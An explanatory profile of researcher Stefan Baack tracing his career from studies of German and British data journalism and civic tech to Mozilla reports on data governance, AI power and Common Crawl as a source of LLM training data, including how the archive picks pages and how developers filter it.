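# Stefan Baack: from research on data journalism to AI training data at Mozilla

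## Who is Stefan Baack, and how did he come to work on AI at Mozilla?

Stefan Baack is a media researcher who studies AI training data and the people who decide what goes into it. He is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam and an associate researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Before that, he worked for several years at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit arm of the organisation behind the Firefox browser. While there, he wrote a 2024 report on Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that crawls part of the web and gives away the archive. He also led a 2025 paper on open training datasets with colleagues at Mozilla and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research laboratory.

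Both publications are about large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn to predict the next piece of text. Developers first train an LLM on a very large body of text, called pre-training data, and then adapt it for use in a product like ChatGPT.

Baack came to this subject from media studies. His doctorate was about data journalism and civic tech. In data journalism, collecting, analysing and presenting structured data is a main part of the reporting. Civic tech means software and data services that help citizens understand, question or deal with their governments. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's 2026 profile, *Dr. Stefan Baack*, his work won the journal *Digital Journalism*'s "Best Article of the Year" award for 2018.

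On the *About* page of his website, Baack says his broad question is how datafication affects democratic visions and practices. Many writers use "datafication" to mean the growing quantification of social life. Baack also uses it to mean changes in how people perceive and understand data.

### Bremen, Groningen and Berlin

Baack studied Media Culture at the University of Bremen. His master's thesis, listed under 2013 on his website, was about the open data movement. Open data is data that anyone may access, use, change and share for any purpose. The thesis examined how the practices, goals and self-image of one organisation, the Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland, related to each other. In 2012 he wrote a guest comment for the German site Netzpolitik asking whether an "open movement" exists. In 2013 he also published a book chapter on WikiLeaks and data-driven journalism, so he was already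 writing about both activists and journalists before his doctorate, which combined the two subjects.

He did that doctorate at the University of Groningen's Centre for Media and Journalism Studies, in the Netherlands, where M.J. Broersma and T.A.C. Witschge supervised him. He defended his thesis, *Knowing what counts: How journalists and civic technologists use and imagine data*, on 19 April 2018, according to the university's *PhD ceremony, S. Baack*. Baack works mostly with qualitative methods such as interviews and ethnography, though he has also used surveys. In 2018 he, Witschge and T. Ziyatdinova also published a research report on European cultural journals for Eurozine.

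His time in Berlin is harder to date, because the institutions describe it differently. One post was at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG):

- Internet Policy Review's *Stefan Baack*, an undated author profile, describes him as a PhD student in Groningen and a research fellow at HIIG at the same time.
- An older, German-language profile from the Weizenbaum Institute has him as an associate researcher at HIIG "since 2017".
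- *Stefan Baack*, a contributor profile on a data journalism website, gives 2017 to 2018.
- OsloMet's *Stefan Baack*, a page from a university in Oslo that hosted him as a fellow in March 2019, places the HIIG post after the PhD.

Most of this is consistent with him joining HIIG in 2017, while he was finishing the thesis, and staying for some months after the defence. If so, the Oslo version would be a loose summary. HIIG's page *Stefan Baack* fits those dates, as it includes blog posts from 2017 and talks up to 1 November 2018. His title is still unclear. HIIG uses both "research fellow" and "former associated researcher", and he may have been one after the other. None of the profiles gives the month he started or left.

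Baack was a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute from October to December 2018, in a group on quantification and social regulation. He then became an associate researcher in its group on digitalisation and the transnational public sphere. The institute gives no dates for that second post, but it overlapped with his job at Mozilla. At the institute he studied cross-border collaboration and the role of leaks in investigative journalism, and in 2021 he and A. Heft published an article on how cross-border reporting spreads among journalists. By April 2024 he was writing about his time at both Berlin institutes in the past tense, and his current association with the Weizenbaum Institute is new.

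### Joining Mozilla's Insights team

Baack probably started at Mozilla around the beginning of 2019. His Weizenbaum fellowship ended in December 2018, and the Oslo page describes him as having "recently" begun work as a research and data analyst for the foundation. The page is undated, but it lists as forthcoming an article that came out later in 2019. The earliest Mozilla report in his own list of publications is from 2020, so the available sources give little more than his job title for his first year or so there.

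The job was in a team called Insights. Its best-known product was the Internet Health Report, which Mozilla launched as a prototype in 2017 to document the state of the internet from year to year. The early editions covered decentralisation, openness, privacy and security, web literacy, and digital inclusion. According to *Internet Health Report*, a page on Mozilla's wiki, the foundation narrowed its programmes to "trustworthy AI" after three editions, and the report adopted the same focus. Baack, a journalism scholar, had joined a team that studied the internet in general, and he came to work on AI largely because Mozilla turned the team towards it within a few years.

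Kasia Odrozek directed the team, under J. Bob Alotta, the vice president for global programs. Solana Larsen edited the annual report, Eeva Moore handled engagement, Neha Ravella managed the research projects, and Baack was the research and data analyst. The team also published studies of particular topics and produced a podcast called *IRL*. In *Mozilla Insights*, the foundation describes the work as a way to inform its own strategic decisions.

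Much of Baack's work there was support. He checked facts for the Internet Health Report and *IRL*, reviewed research, suggested which publications to feature, and proposed data visualisations. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, he supported Mozilla's policy and campaigns teams as well. He also did his own research on data governance, meaning who controls a body of data and on what terms.

### The 2020 scan of data governance

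The first large result was a worldwide survey of projects that handle data differently from the big technology companies. *Alternative Data Governance Approaches* (Baack, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these projects with companies like Facebook, which obtain all the rights to people's data through their consent, in exchange for a free service, and keep all the value. According to the report, this arrangement is dangerous because companies hoard data that others could use, and because they share data in ways that expose people to risks they do not know about.

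The team looked for projects that shifted control towards the people whom the data describes, shared the benefits among several parties, or managed the data on behalf of multiple interests. Over six weeks in May and June 2020, the team ran a public survey in seven languages, which drew 70 responses, and consulted existing databases. Seven regional researchers also searched and conducted interviews in local languages. The resulting database covered 110 initiatives from 37 countries. Non-profits ran 55% of them, and health was the most common field, at 25%.

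Baack and Maxwell then sorted the initiatives by the benefit each claimed to offer, whom it was for, and its sector. They identified five types and noted that a project can belong to more than one.

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Passes data from one group to another without payment, often from patients to medical researchers | Salus, a Spanish health data cooperative |
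| Individual control | Lets people manage, and sometimes sell, their own data | Aiisma, a marketplace that rewards people for sharing data |
| Group protection and empowerment | Uses data to defend the interests of a community | Driver's Seat, a cooperative of ride-hail drivers |
| Public-facing data collection | Gathers data and publishes it | SaveEcoBot, which combines air quality readings in Ukraine |
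| Data exchange network | Pools data from many organisations | The California Data Collaborative, for water professionals |

The main finding was that only Western Europe and North America showed ample evidence of such activity. Elsewhere, the people the researchers consulted mostly took "alternative data governance" to mean open data, or collecting data to challenge official figures. The database contained no initiative in Africa or Southeast Asia that claimed to give people more control over their data. The regional researchers cited weak data protection laws as one reason. In the Middle East and North Africa, digital rights groups also had more urgent problems, such as government hacking and surveillance.

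This finding needs some caution, for reasons the team gives in the report. The team drew its concepts from discussions in North America and Europe, and terms like "data trust" were hard to translate. Very few people answered the survey in a language other than English. A search with different concepts might have found more, so the gap between regions is partly due to the terms the team used.

A second limitation matters more for the subject of the report. The team classified the initiatives by what they said about themselves, without checking those claims. Although the research was about governance, very few of the initiatives published anything about how they made decisions or who was accountable to whom. A parallel literature review had identified seven models of data governance, but the team could not easily match them to the projects it had found.

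The scan also included a small test of the idea, popular that year, that the COVID-19 pandemic was producing new ways to govern data. Of the 110 initiatives, 24 were explicitly connected to the pandemic. Only nine of those were new, while thirteen applied an approach their makers had developed earlier. The researchers concluded that the pandemic had mainly helped existing ideas spread.

Mozilla used the study to inform its Data Futures Lab, which funds experiments of this kind. In March 2021 the Mozilla Foundation extended the database to organisations that support such projects.

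### Power over AI: the 2022 report

Baack's next major project, with Larsen, was *Who Has Power Over AI?*, a compilation of facts and figures for the 2022 Internet Health Report. The rest of that year's report was a five-episode season of the *IRL* podcast. In the press release *AI in Real Life* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation said the top challenge for the health of the internet was the growing disparity between those who benefit from AI and those it harms.

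The compilation was meant to show this disparity with numbers from existing research, several of which concern datasets. Across more than 26,000 research papers, over half of the datasets used to benchmark AI came from 12 elite institutions and technology companies in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. Mozilla (2022) also argued that many of the most popular datasets consist of internet material that leans heavily towards English-speaking, American, white and male perspectives. It attributed the racist and sexist stereotypes in the output of OpenAI's LLM GPT-3 largely to the model's training data.

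Other figures covered research funding and content moderation. Large technology companies funded nearly half of the most influential papers in machine learning. About 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, yet in 2020 the company spent only 13% of its moderation hours on misinformation in other countries.

Baack and Larsen took these figures from other studies, so each is only as reliable as its source. Their selection also supported an argument. Mozilla has said that the Internet Health Report expresses its own "voice and opinions", though it wants those to be based on research. The compilation is still useful for following Baack's career, because it is the first of his listed Mozilla publications to treat the origin of training data as a question of power.

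### The 2023 explainer and the turn to training data

On 2 August 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Mozilla published Baack's post *The human decisions that shape generative AI*. In it, he asks when people make the important decisions in building a text generator. He divides the process into pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate the patterns of the language in its data, and fine-tuning, in which developers adapt that model to a particular task. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by teaching a version of GPT-3 to respond to users' instructions, and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot came from another version, trained further on billions of lines of code.

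The distinction matters for accountability because different people may be responsible for each phase. A company that builds a product on someone else's model did not choose the pre-training data. Baack concluded that regulators need to take both phases seriously and use a different approach to each.

The post is an explainer with no new evidence, but it announced a study of who creates the popular pre-training datasets, what values guide them, and how they decide what to filter out. The blogger Doug Belshaw quoted the announcement in *If LLMs are puppets, who's pulling the strings?* Baack planned to use interviews and public statements, as he had in his earlier research on journalists and activists. The report on Common Crawl followed six months later, in February 2024.

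### The staff cuts and his present post

In late 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut 30% of its staff, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024). TechSpot reported that the foundation had around 120 employees at the time, which would mean roughly 36 jobs. Its executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff in an email on 30 October that the advocacy and global programs divisions were no longer part of the organisation. A spokesman, Brandon Borrman, told Silicon Republic that advocacy itself would remain central to the foundation's work.

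Insights had worked under the vice president for global programs, and It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down* lists the Internet Health Report unit as part of that division. Mozilla's wiki now refers to the "onetime Insights team". The cuts therefore very likely ended the team in its old form, but perhaps not all at once, since Larsen remained lead editor of Mozilla Insights until 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*).

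It is not on record whether Baack lost his job in the cuts or left later. In January 2025, Mozilla published the paper on open datasets that he led, and by July 2026 the Weizenbaum Institute described his time at Mozilla in the past tense. An evidently outdated author page on the Mozilla Foundation's website still lists him as a research and data analyst for Insights.

His current term at the Weizenbaum Institute runs from 1 July 2026 to 14 October 2027, in a research group called "Digitalization and Opening up Science". The institute lists his affiliation as the University of Amsterdam but gives no starting date for his post there. He continues to work on AI training data, as well as open source AI and new web standards that respond to generative AI. At the Weizenbaum Institute, he focuses on critically studying how people evaluate generative AI.

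## What did his research on data journalism and civic tech find?

In his dissertation, *Knowing what counts* (2018), Baack studied data journalists and data activists to address his broad question about datafication and democracy. He chose them because they pioneered the use of data in journalism and civil society and others in those fields look to them as examples. He concluded that data changes both how people pursue older democratic ideals and who pursues them. For example, journalists had long seen holding governments to account as their job, but by the 2010s programmers at non-profits were doing some of that work with websites and databases.

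The dissertation has three case studies. The first is about what open data activists in Germany believed. The second is about how mySociety, a British civic tech organisation that had strongly influenced the German scene, used data in practice. In the third, Baack examined how journalists and civic technologists worked together.

### Raw data as source code

The first case was the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, which Baack studied in the article *Datafication and empowerment* (2015). He conducted ten interviews with members of the foundation's core team between September 2012 and January 2013, and analysed nine documents, including the organisation's descriptions of itself. He began this research for his master's thesis.

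The activists' reasoning started from a distinction between data, information and knowledge. In their view, raw data consists of uninterpreted symbols. It becomes information once someone structures it and puts it in context, and information becomes knowledge once people can understand it and act on it. So people without access to the data cannot use it to produce their own knowledge.

The activists then compared data to software. Programmers write source code, which humans can read, and a computer translates it into binary instructions. A company that releases only the binary keeps users from seeing how the program works or changing it. The activists thought governments did something similar when they published a summary or held a press conference but withheld the data. Outsiders could not see how officials had reached their interpretation, which gave the government a "monopoly of interpretation".

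The analogy is not exact, because the same source code normally gives the same program, while two people can read the same figures differently. But the activists wanted people to be able to interpret data differently. The foundation's chairman spoke of allowing "more interpretation of truth".

Many scholars object to the term "raw data" because someone always decides what to collect and how. The activists, who used "raw" to mean "as collected", did not deny this, and one developer told Baack that such data "is not really neutral". They wanted governments to publish it so that others could examine its biases. This answers only part of the objection, because people still can't see what governments never collected.

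People also have to be able to use the data, so the activists set conditions for how governments should release it. It should meet the legal definition of open data and be complete, timely and in an open, machine-readable format. They made exceptions for personal data and data crucial to security.

The activists' idea of political participation also came from open source software. In an open source project, people decide whether to contribute, and one developer believed that politics could work the same way. The activists wanted citizens to join in decisions on particular issues between elections. They did not want to replace parliaments, and they were rather sceptical of referendums. They had no fixed model for such participation and expected public authorities to experiment, mainly at the local level.

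The activists also knew that most citizens have neither the time nor the expertise to analyse a large dataset. They therefore thought the public needed data intermediaries, people or organisations that turn raw data into something others can use. They thought journalists could fill this role but would have to get better at handling large datasets, publish the data behind their stories and cooperate more closely with readers. One developer called the habit of withholding that data a "fundamental bug of newspapers".

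Activists also acted as intermediaries. The website Frankfurt-Gestalten.de put information from Frankfurt's local parliaments on a map, so that residents could look up and discuss building projects in their street. The activists, one of whom told Baack that they had "discovered software as a lobbying tool", used the site to press public institutions to offer similar services.

Baack himself was more guarded. He argued that these ideas could help the public make sense of data and act on it. But he asked whether voluntary participation could work on a large scale, how anyone would ensure that governments had not manipulated the data, and whether people who already had power would benefit most. He also warned about the activists' idealism and how much technical skill their activism demands. His interviews could not settle these questions because they covered what the activists believed and built,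 not what citizens did with the results.

### What mySociety expected data to do

The second case appeared in April 2018 in the article *Civic Tech at mySociety*, whose subtitle refers to the "imagined affordances" of data. An affordance is something an object lets people do, such as pulling a door open by its handle. Affordances are partly imagined because people act on what they expect a technology to do, and their expectations depend on their culture and history. A reporter might see a record of parliamentary votes as evidence for a story, while a programmer might see it as material for a public website.

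Baack found that civic technologists saw themselves as facilitating civic engagement. They used data in ways meant to give the public more power in dealing with governments.

He described two examples of this in an early blog post on the research, *Talk about the practices of values of civic hacking at mySociety* (2015). One was FixMyStreet, a website launched in 2007 for reporting local problems such as potholes. Residents often did not know which council was responsible, and council websites tended to have technical forms that were hard to find. FixMyStreet users click on a map and describe the problem, and the site works out which council should receive the report.

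mySociety had no particular interest in potholes. Someone whose report leads to a repair learns that dealing with the authorities is not futile, and an interviewee called the site "a gateway drug into bigger civic engagement".

The other example was TheyWorkForYou, which covers the UK's parliaments. The parliaments already published transcripts of speeches, but usually as PDF files. mySociety extracted the text and labelled its parts, for example by speaker, so users can search the speeches and receive an email whenever someone in parliament mentions a topic like climate change. Baack thought this went further than transparency, because people could keep track of parliament without spending much time on it.

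These were early findings from documents and a couple of interviews. They explain what mySociety hoped to achieve but do not measure whether people who report a pothole become more politically active.

### Facilitating and gatekeeping

In *Practically Engaged* (2018), the article on his third case, Baack asked how data journalists and civic technologists relate to each other's work. He opened it with a 2009 speech by Alan Rusbridger, then the editor of *The Guardian*. Rusbridger said that sites like FixMyStreet and TheyWorkForYou had a lot in common with conventional journalism, but he did not know whether they were journalism, or whether that mattered.

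Baack conducted 29 interviews with 27 people, 22 of them face to face. Most interviews included a mapping exercise, in which the interviewee drew all the communities they belonged to and the groups that influenced their work. He also collected material about the interviewees online and did fieldwork at conferences and at many workshops in Berlin. He kept adding new people and material as his categories developed.

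Baack placed the work of people in data journalism and civic tech on a scale between facilitating and gatekeeping. Facilitating means enabling others to act themselves. Gatekeeping is the traditional role of journalists, who select information they consider important for the public and try to influence public debate with it. In a later handbook chapter, *Data Journalism's Ties With Civic Tech*, he gave the example of parliamentary monitoring websites. They facilitate by letting users search through speeches, but no editor selects the ones that matter.

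He then divided the people on this scale into four groups, mainly by their education and the kind of organisation they worked in.

| Group | Usual workplace | How they see themselves | What they use data for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizers | Established national news media | Traditional investigative journalists | Testing a hypothesis for a story |
| Experimenters | Start-ups, or independent developer teams in media companies | Technologists who work in journalism | Showing readers how an issue affects them personally |
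| Translators | Organisations between journalism and civic tech | Journalists and activists at once | Investigating, and helping others to investigate |
| Facilitators | Non-profits | Suppliers of tools for others | Building services that many people can reuse |

The groups are simplified types that Baack named himself. He said the boundaries between them are blurry, but that every interviewee clearly leaned towards one.

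Normalizers are closest to gatekeeping. Several of them compared data journalism to interviewing, and one said that nobody calls a reporter who does lots of interviews an "interview journalist". A typical example of their work is a story by the news site Zeit Online on violence against refugees in Germany. The journalists suspected that the authorities were mostly failing to identify and convict the attackers. They collected data on the status of every investigation and were ready to drop the story if they were wrong. They published a conventional article with a few charts.

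Experimenters cared less about whether their work counted as journalism. For example, the newspaper *Berliner Morgenpost* used data from the city to map noise levels in Berlin street by street. Readers could enter their address to check the noise outside their home, and decide for themselves what was interesting.

Baack's example of Translators was Correctiv, a non-profit newsroom that had hired two former members of the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany. Its investigation of German nursing homes produced a series of stories, a television documentary and a searchable database. Readers could extend the investigation through a button in the database that opened a ready-made freedom of information request for a home's inspection reports. If the request succeeded, the site added the documents to the database automatically.

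Facilitators are at the other end of the scale from Normalizers, and Baack described them using the example of mySociety. For the 2015 British election, mySociety built YourNextMP, a database of all the candidates, which volunteers helped to fill. At the time there was no central government database of candidates, only a couple of commercial ones. Local journalists and activist groups put mySociety's candidate lists on their own websites. mySociety did not write stories about the candidates, and its staff rejected the word "journalism" for their work. They thought the organisation had more in common with eBay or Amazon than with a news company, because its services had to be popular and reliable to change what people consider normal.

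### The railway bridges

Work also passed from one group to another. Members of the German parliament can put formal questions, called minor interpellations, to the government. The Green party used one to obtain data on the condition of every railway bridge in the country. But the locations were in a format that the railway company, Deutsche Bahn, had developed for itself, so the data was hard for others to map.

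Journalists at Zeit Online converted the locations into latitude and longitude and used the data for a story. They then published the converted data so that others could work with it. One of them told Baack, "We actually freed this data".

The bridge investigation, which began with a party's question, later helped inspire KleineAnfragen.de, a portal that the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany built. The portal collected data from minor interpellations in federal and local parliaments, made it searchable and offered email alerts for keywords. Many of the journalists Baack interviewed came to use it as a standard tool for finding stories. Baack named the investigation as only one of several inspirations, so the portal might have been built without it.

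Journalists and civic technologists did not always contribute equally. In Heilbronn, a local newspaper and a group of volunteer programmers built a tool for looking up tap water quality. The journalists provided direction and an audience, while the programmers did the technical work mostly for free, though the newspaper sometimes paid them.

Within journalism, some Normalizers worried about colleagues who put less emphasis on gatekeeping, and some Experimenters felt pressure to make their work look more journalistic. But Baack found no sign that facilitating was weakening gatekeeping. Most of his interviewees were Normalizers at leading national newspapers, who had more authority than the other groups to define what journalism is. The people who preferred facilitating did not oppose gatekeeping, and they counted journalists among the people they were helping.

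### Do the findings hold outside Berlin?

Baack chose Berlin because it had many influential data journalists and an active civic tech scene, and because both had good contacts abroad. He wrote that the findings therefore "should be applicable and generalizable beyond the local settings".

Journalists and civic technologists met all the time in Berlin, and Correctiv had its offices in the same building as the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany. These close contacts make Berlin unusual. In a city without them, the two groups might have much less to do with each other.

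For a study published in 2019, Baack, David Cheruiyot and Raul Ferrer-Conill interviewed 29 people at data-driven non-profits in 13 European and African countries. According to a summary by NewsLab, the civic technologists wanted to help both the public and journalists act more effectively. Those in the UK and Germany saw themselves as a "tool supplier" and did not look for stories. The African organisations positioned themselves as alternative data journalism organisations and put a lot of work into training journalists.

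A likely reason is that African newsrooms were doing less of this work themselves. Traditional news organisations had few data-driven projects, and non-profits such as Code for Africa had stepped in, according to Africa Is a Country's *If data is the answer, what are the African questions?* (2018).

Facilitating therefore seems to apply in other countries, but the division of labour that Baack saw in Germany and the UK does not. The study is a weaker test than the number of countries suggests, because it had about two interviewees per country and the "tool suppliers" came from the two countries where Baack had done his earlier research.

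The African cases may not be fully independent of the European ones, either. Wright and colleagues point out in *Data Journalism Beyond Majority World Countries* that funded projects often carry American and European ideas about data journalism to poorer parts of the world. Some of the similarity between the continents could therefore be due to the funding. Baack was more careful in his handbook chapter than in 2018, and wrote that the ties between data journalists and other people who work with data "are distinct in different regions".

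*Practically Engaged* has 86 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Fubini (2023), in *More than just shifting boundaries*, drew on Baack's work, among others, to compare two non-profits, Openpolis in Rome and Civio in Madrid. Both began with transparency and public data and later started producing journalism. Fubini calls this combination "informative activism" and treats it as a new form of activism. The two organisations look a lot like Baack's Translators, so they are some evidence that this group exists outside Germany, although Baack was classifying individuals rather than organisations.

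For *The Positions of Data-Related Peripheral Actors in Journalism Practice*, Ahva (2025) interviewed nine people at companies that provide data analytics to Finnish newsrooms. Like Baack, Ahva looked at what people do instead of assuming that only journalists practise journalism. The analysis centres on measurement, product development and consulting, and does not use the four groups. The interviewees work with newsrooms as commercial suppliers, whereas the people in Baack's study came together partly because they wanted to provide a public service.

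These studies support the broader idea that people outside newsrooms help shape journalism, but none of them sorts a new set of people into the four groups, so that scheme remains largely untested.

### Reporting across borders

Baack's 2021 article with Annett Heft on cross-border reporting is a case study of the collaboration "Europe's Far Right". Seven newspapers jointly investigated far-right parties before the 2019 European Parliament election, according to Freie Universität Berlin. Heft and Baack called individual journalists who drive the adoption of cross-border reporting "intermediaries of change". They found that the network expanded the journalists' capacity for research, and that the experience and foreign contacts they gained made it easier to set up further collaborations. However, this way of working might also foster insecure working conditions and competition.

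## What did his study of Common Crawl find?

Baack published two versions of his Common Crawl study in 2024. The longer version, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, is a Mozilla report from February. A shorter one, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, appeared in June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. He found that most text models of the time were trained on Common Crawl, although it contains only a small and uneven part of the web, and that AI developers often took too little care in filtering it.

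Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007. He had worked at Google for four years after it bought an advertising company he co-founded, and he worried that Google's data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small companies to have the kind of web data that only large search engines had. For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were mainly researchers. AI developers became the largest group after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in 2020.

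### Studying the archive as infrastructure

Other researchers had already found hate speech and pornography in the archive. Baack asked what the people who run it want it to be used for, and what that means for AI models. He called the archive infrastructure because developers train models on filtered versions of it rather than on the archive itself. They either remove much of the material themselves or use a version someone else has filtered. A decision at Common Crawl can therefore affect many datasets.

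One of his examples was BigScience, an international project that built an open LLM in 2021 and 2022. Its members included a filtered version of Common Crawl partly because other developers had used the archive, and leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

For the study, Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each. The organisation had only three employees at the time, so he supplemented the interviews with documents. He read through 376 threads on its public mailing list, searched older ones by keyword, and analysed posts from eight threads. He also used the organisation's website, the engineer's slides, three published interviews with Elbaz, and two articles quoting former directors.

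These sources are good evidence of what Common Crawl's staff intended, but weaker evidence about AI developers, whom Baack did not interview. His criticism of how developers filter the data is based on their published papers and other people's studies. He also focused on crawls from 2017 onwards, so his account of the process may not apply to models trained on a lot of older data.

### The count of 47 models

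For the report, Baack also reviewed 47 text-generating LLMs released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them, or 64%, used a filtered version of Common Crawl in pre-training. He took the models mainly from two academic surveys and checked the research paper for each one. He left out image generators and models that developers had adapted from an existing LLM.

The true share may be higher, because some developers did not say what they had used. OpenAI gave no information about the training data for GPT-4, and neither did Meta for Llama 2. However, every model counts equally regardless of how many people use it, and a model counts as using Common Crawl even if only some of its training text came from there.

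The 64% figure covers only the period up to October 2023. Developers continued to use the archive after that. For example, *Nemotron-CC* (2024) introduced a new filtered version and tested it on models whose training text was 73% English Common Crawl data, though one example doesn't show what the overall percentage is now.

### How much of GPT-3 came from Common Crawl?

Baack wrote in both versions that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl. A token is a word or part of a word. The figure is correct for the text OpenAI collected, but not for the text it used in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give the amounts for five sources:

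| Source | Tokens collected | Share of tokens collected | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% |

The last two columns differ because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better. It trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so about 180 billion came from Common Crawl, less than half of the Common Crawl tokens it had. It went through Wikipedia more than three times.

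Common Crawl was still by far the largest source, and Baack's argument works just as well with 60%. But his statement that the "vast majority" of the training data came from it is too strong. Common Crawl makes the same mistake on its website, where it puts its share of "training tokens" at more than 80%.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A crawler can find new pages by following links, but this also leads it to a lot of spam. From 2013 to 2016, Common Crawl relied mostly on lists of addresses donated by other companies, such as the search engine start-up blekko. As the donations dwindled, it switched to ranking whole websites, or domains, by their "harmonic centrality".

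This is a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from other domains. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, set out some basic properties that a measure of importance in a network should have, and found that only harmonic centrality had all of them. The score of a domain *x* is:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here *d(y,x)* is the smallest number of links needed to get from domain *y* to domain *x*. If there is no route, the distance is infinite and *y* adds zero. An older measure, closeness centrality, adds up the distances before taking the reciprocal, so unreachable domains cause problems, as *In-Core Computation of Geometric Centralities with HyperBall* (2013) explains.

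Suppose there are only five domains, A to E. B and C link to A, D links to B, and E has no links to or from the others. A gets 1 point from B, 1 from C, and ½ from D, which is two links away, so it scores 2.5. B scores 1, because only D links to it. C, D and E score 0, however good their pages are, because no domain links to them.

Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages, while harmonic centrality treats all linking domains alike. The crawl engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality was better at avoiding spam, though Baack did not test this.

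Common Crawl keeps the addresses it knows about in a database called CrawlDB, which held about 25 billion URLs in August 2023. The database is not public, as the crawl engineer, Sebastian Nagel, confirmed on the mailing list in *Mixture of questions* (2023). For each monthly crawl, Common Crawl selects pages from it roughly as follows:

1. The domain's score determines how many of its pages the crawl may include.
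2. Common Crawl applies the domain's score to its individual pages and ranks them.
3. It adjusts the scores to favour pages it has never fetched, or has not fetched for some time.
4. It moves the minimum score up or down until the crawl reaches the monthly limit.

Common Crawl is therefore more likely to include a domain with a high score, and it takes more pages from that domain. At the time of the study, a crawl contained three to five billion URLs. The director said a crawl ten times larger would bring in "more junk" from lower-ranked pages. Crawls have since shrunk, and the October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl.

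### Neither the whole web nor a representative sample

Common Crawl's staff reject the claim, often made by journalists and AI developers, that it is a copy of the internet. The engineer told Baack that the share of the web it covers is "very, very small", and in his slides, *Common Crawl* (2023), he called the data "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl".

Each crawl in the study's period took between 12% and 20% of the URLs in a database that itself held only a selection of URLs. About half the pages in a crawl had already appeared in earlier ones. Common Crawl never copies a whole domain, so it has some Wikipedia articles but not all.

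A large sample can still be representative, but only if people know what it is a sample of and how likely each part was to be included. Nobody knows how big the web is. Common Crawl's selection also favours domains with many links, which makes pages by marginalised communities less likely to appear.

Common Crawl can't collect some pages because it obeys robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. Facebook and *The New York Times* block most or all of their pages. If the only link to a page is in a Facebook post, Common Crawl will never find that page. Because its servers are in the United States, websites available in several languages tend to send it the English version.

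In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues measured the geographical imbalance in C4, Google's filtered, English-language version of the April 2019 crawl. They looked up where 175,000 of its pages were hosted, and 51.3% were in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. These numbers exaggerate the imbalance if many Indian and Nigerian websites use servers abroad.

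The engineer told Baack that the archive was "reasonably representative", but he meant that it contains a lot of relevant material. That is a much weaker claim than saying it reflects the web or the people who use it.

### Why Common Crawl leaves harmful content in

Common Crawl does not remove hate speech. Its director told Baack that removing it to suit AI developers would make the archive less useful to a researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in a particular country. The director thought people should deal with such content "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

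This is a good argument for keeping the pages, but Baack pointed out that it does not make the archive neutral, because ranking domains by their links is already a choice about what matters. Common Crawl could also keep harmful pages and label them. That would help both groups, but its staff would have to decide what counts as harmful.

Spam is the one exception to the policy. In 2011 Common Crawl argued for leaving it in, since people building spam filters might need it. Common Crawl now tries to keep spam out, and its staff sometimes intervene by hand, because a crawler can get stuck in a network of linked spam pages.

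### Four ways of filtering, and their faults

The rest of the work falls to AI developers. Baack described four common methods:

- **Language filtering:** Software detects the language of each page, and developers usually keep only English.
- **Keywords and simple rules:** Developers delete pages that contain certain words, or lines that do not end in a punctuation mark.
- **AI classifiers:** Developers choose a reference dataset they consider good, and train a small model to keep pages that resemble it.
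- **Deduplication:** Developers remove text that is identical or very similar to other text.

C4's filtering relies heavily on keywords and rules. Google deleted every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. This step alone removed about 30 million documents. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

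The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets classified the dialects, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are very large. C4 still kept plenty of odd material. Its largest source was Google's patent website, which includes machine translations of foreign patents.

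EleutherAI used a classifier to make Pile-CC for its dataset The Pile. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) write that they extracted the text from the original HTML, kept only English pages, and trained the classifier to recognise pages similar to those in OpenWebText2. That dataset contains pages that Reddit users had shared through links with a combined score of at least three. They also removed duplicates, which made up 26% of the Common Crawl documents.

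The classifier treated a page as "high quality" if it was similar enough to what Reddit users liked. Gao and colleagues set the threshold to keep about 24% of the pages, because that gave them the amount of text they needed. Other settings they listed would have kept 59% or 6%.

Baack objected to Reddit as the standard because its users are mostly white and male, and because some of its communities were toxic. He also argued, based on a 2021 paper by Leo Gao, the lead author of The Pile, that a strict classifier can favour pages that only superficially resemble good ones.

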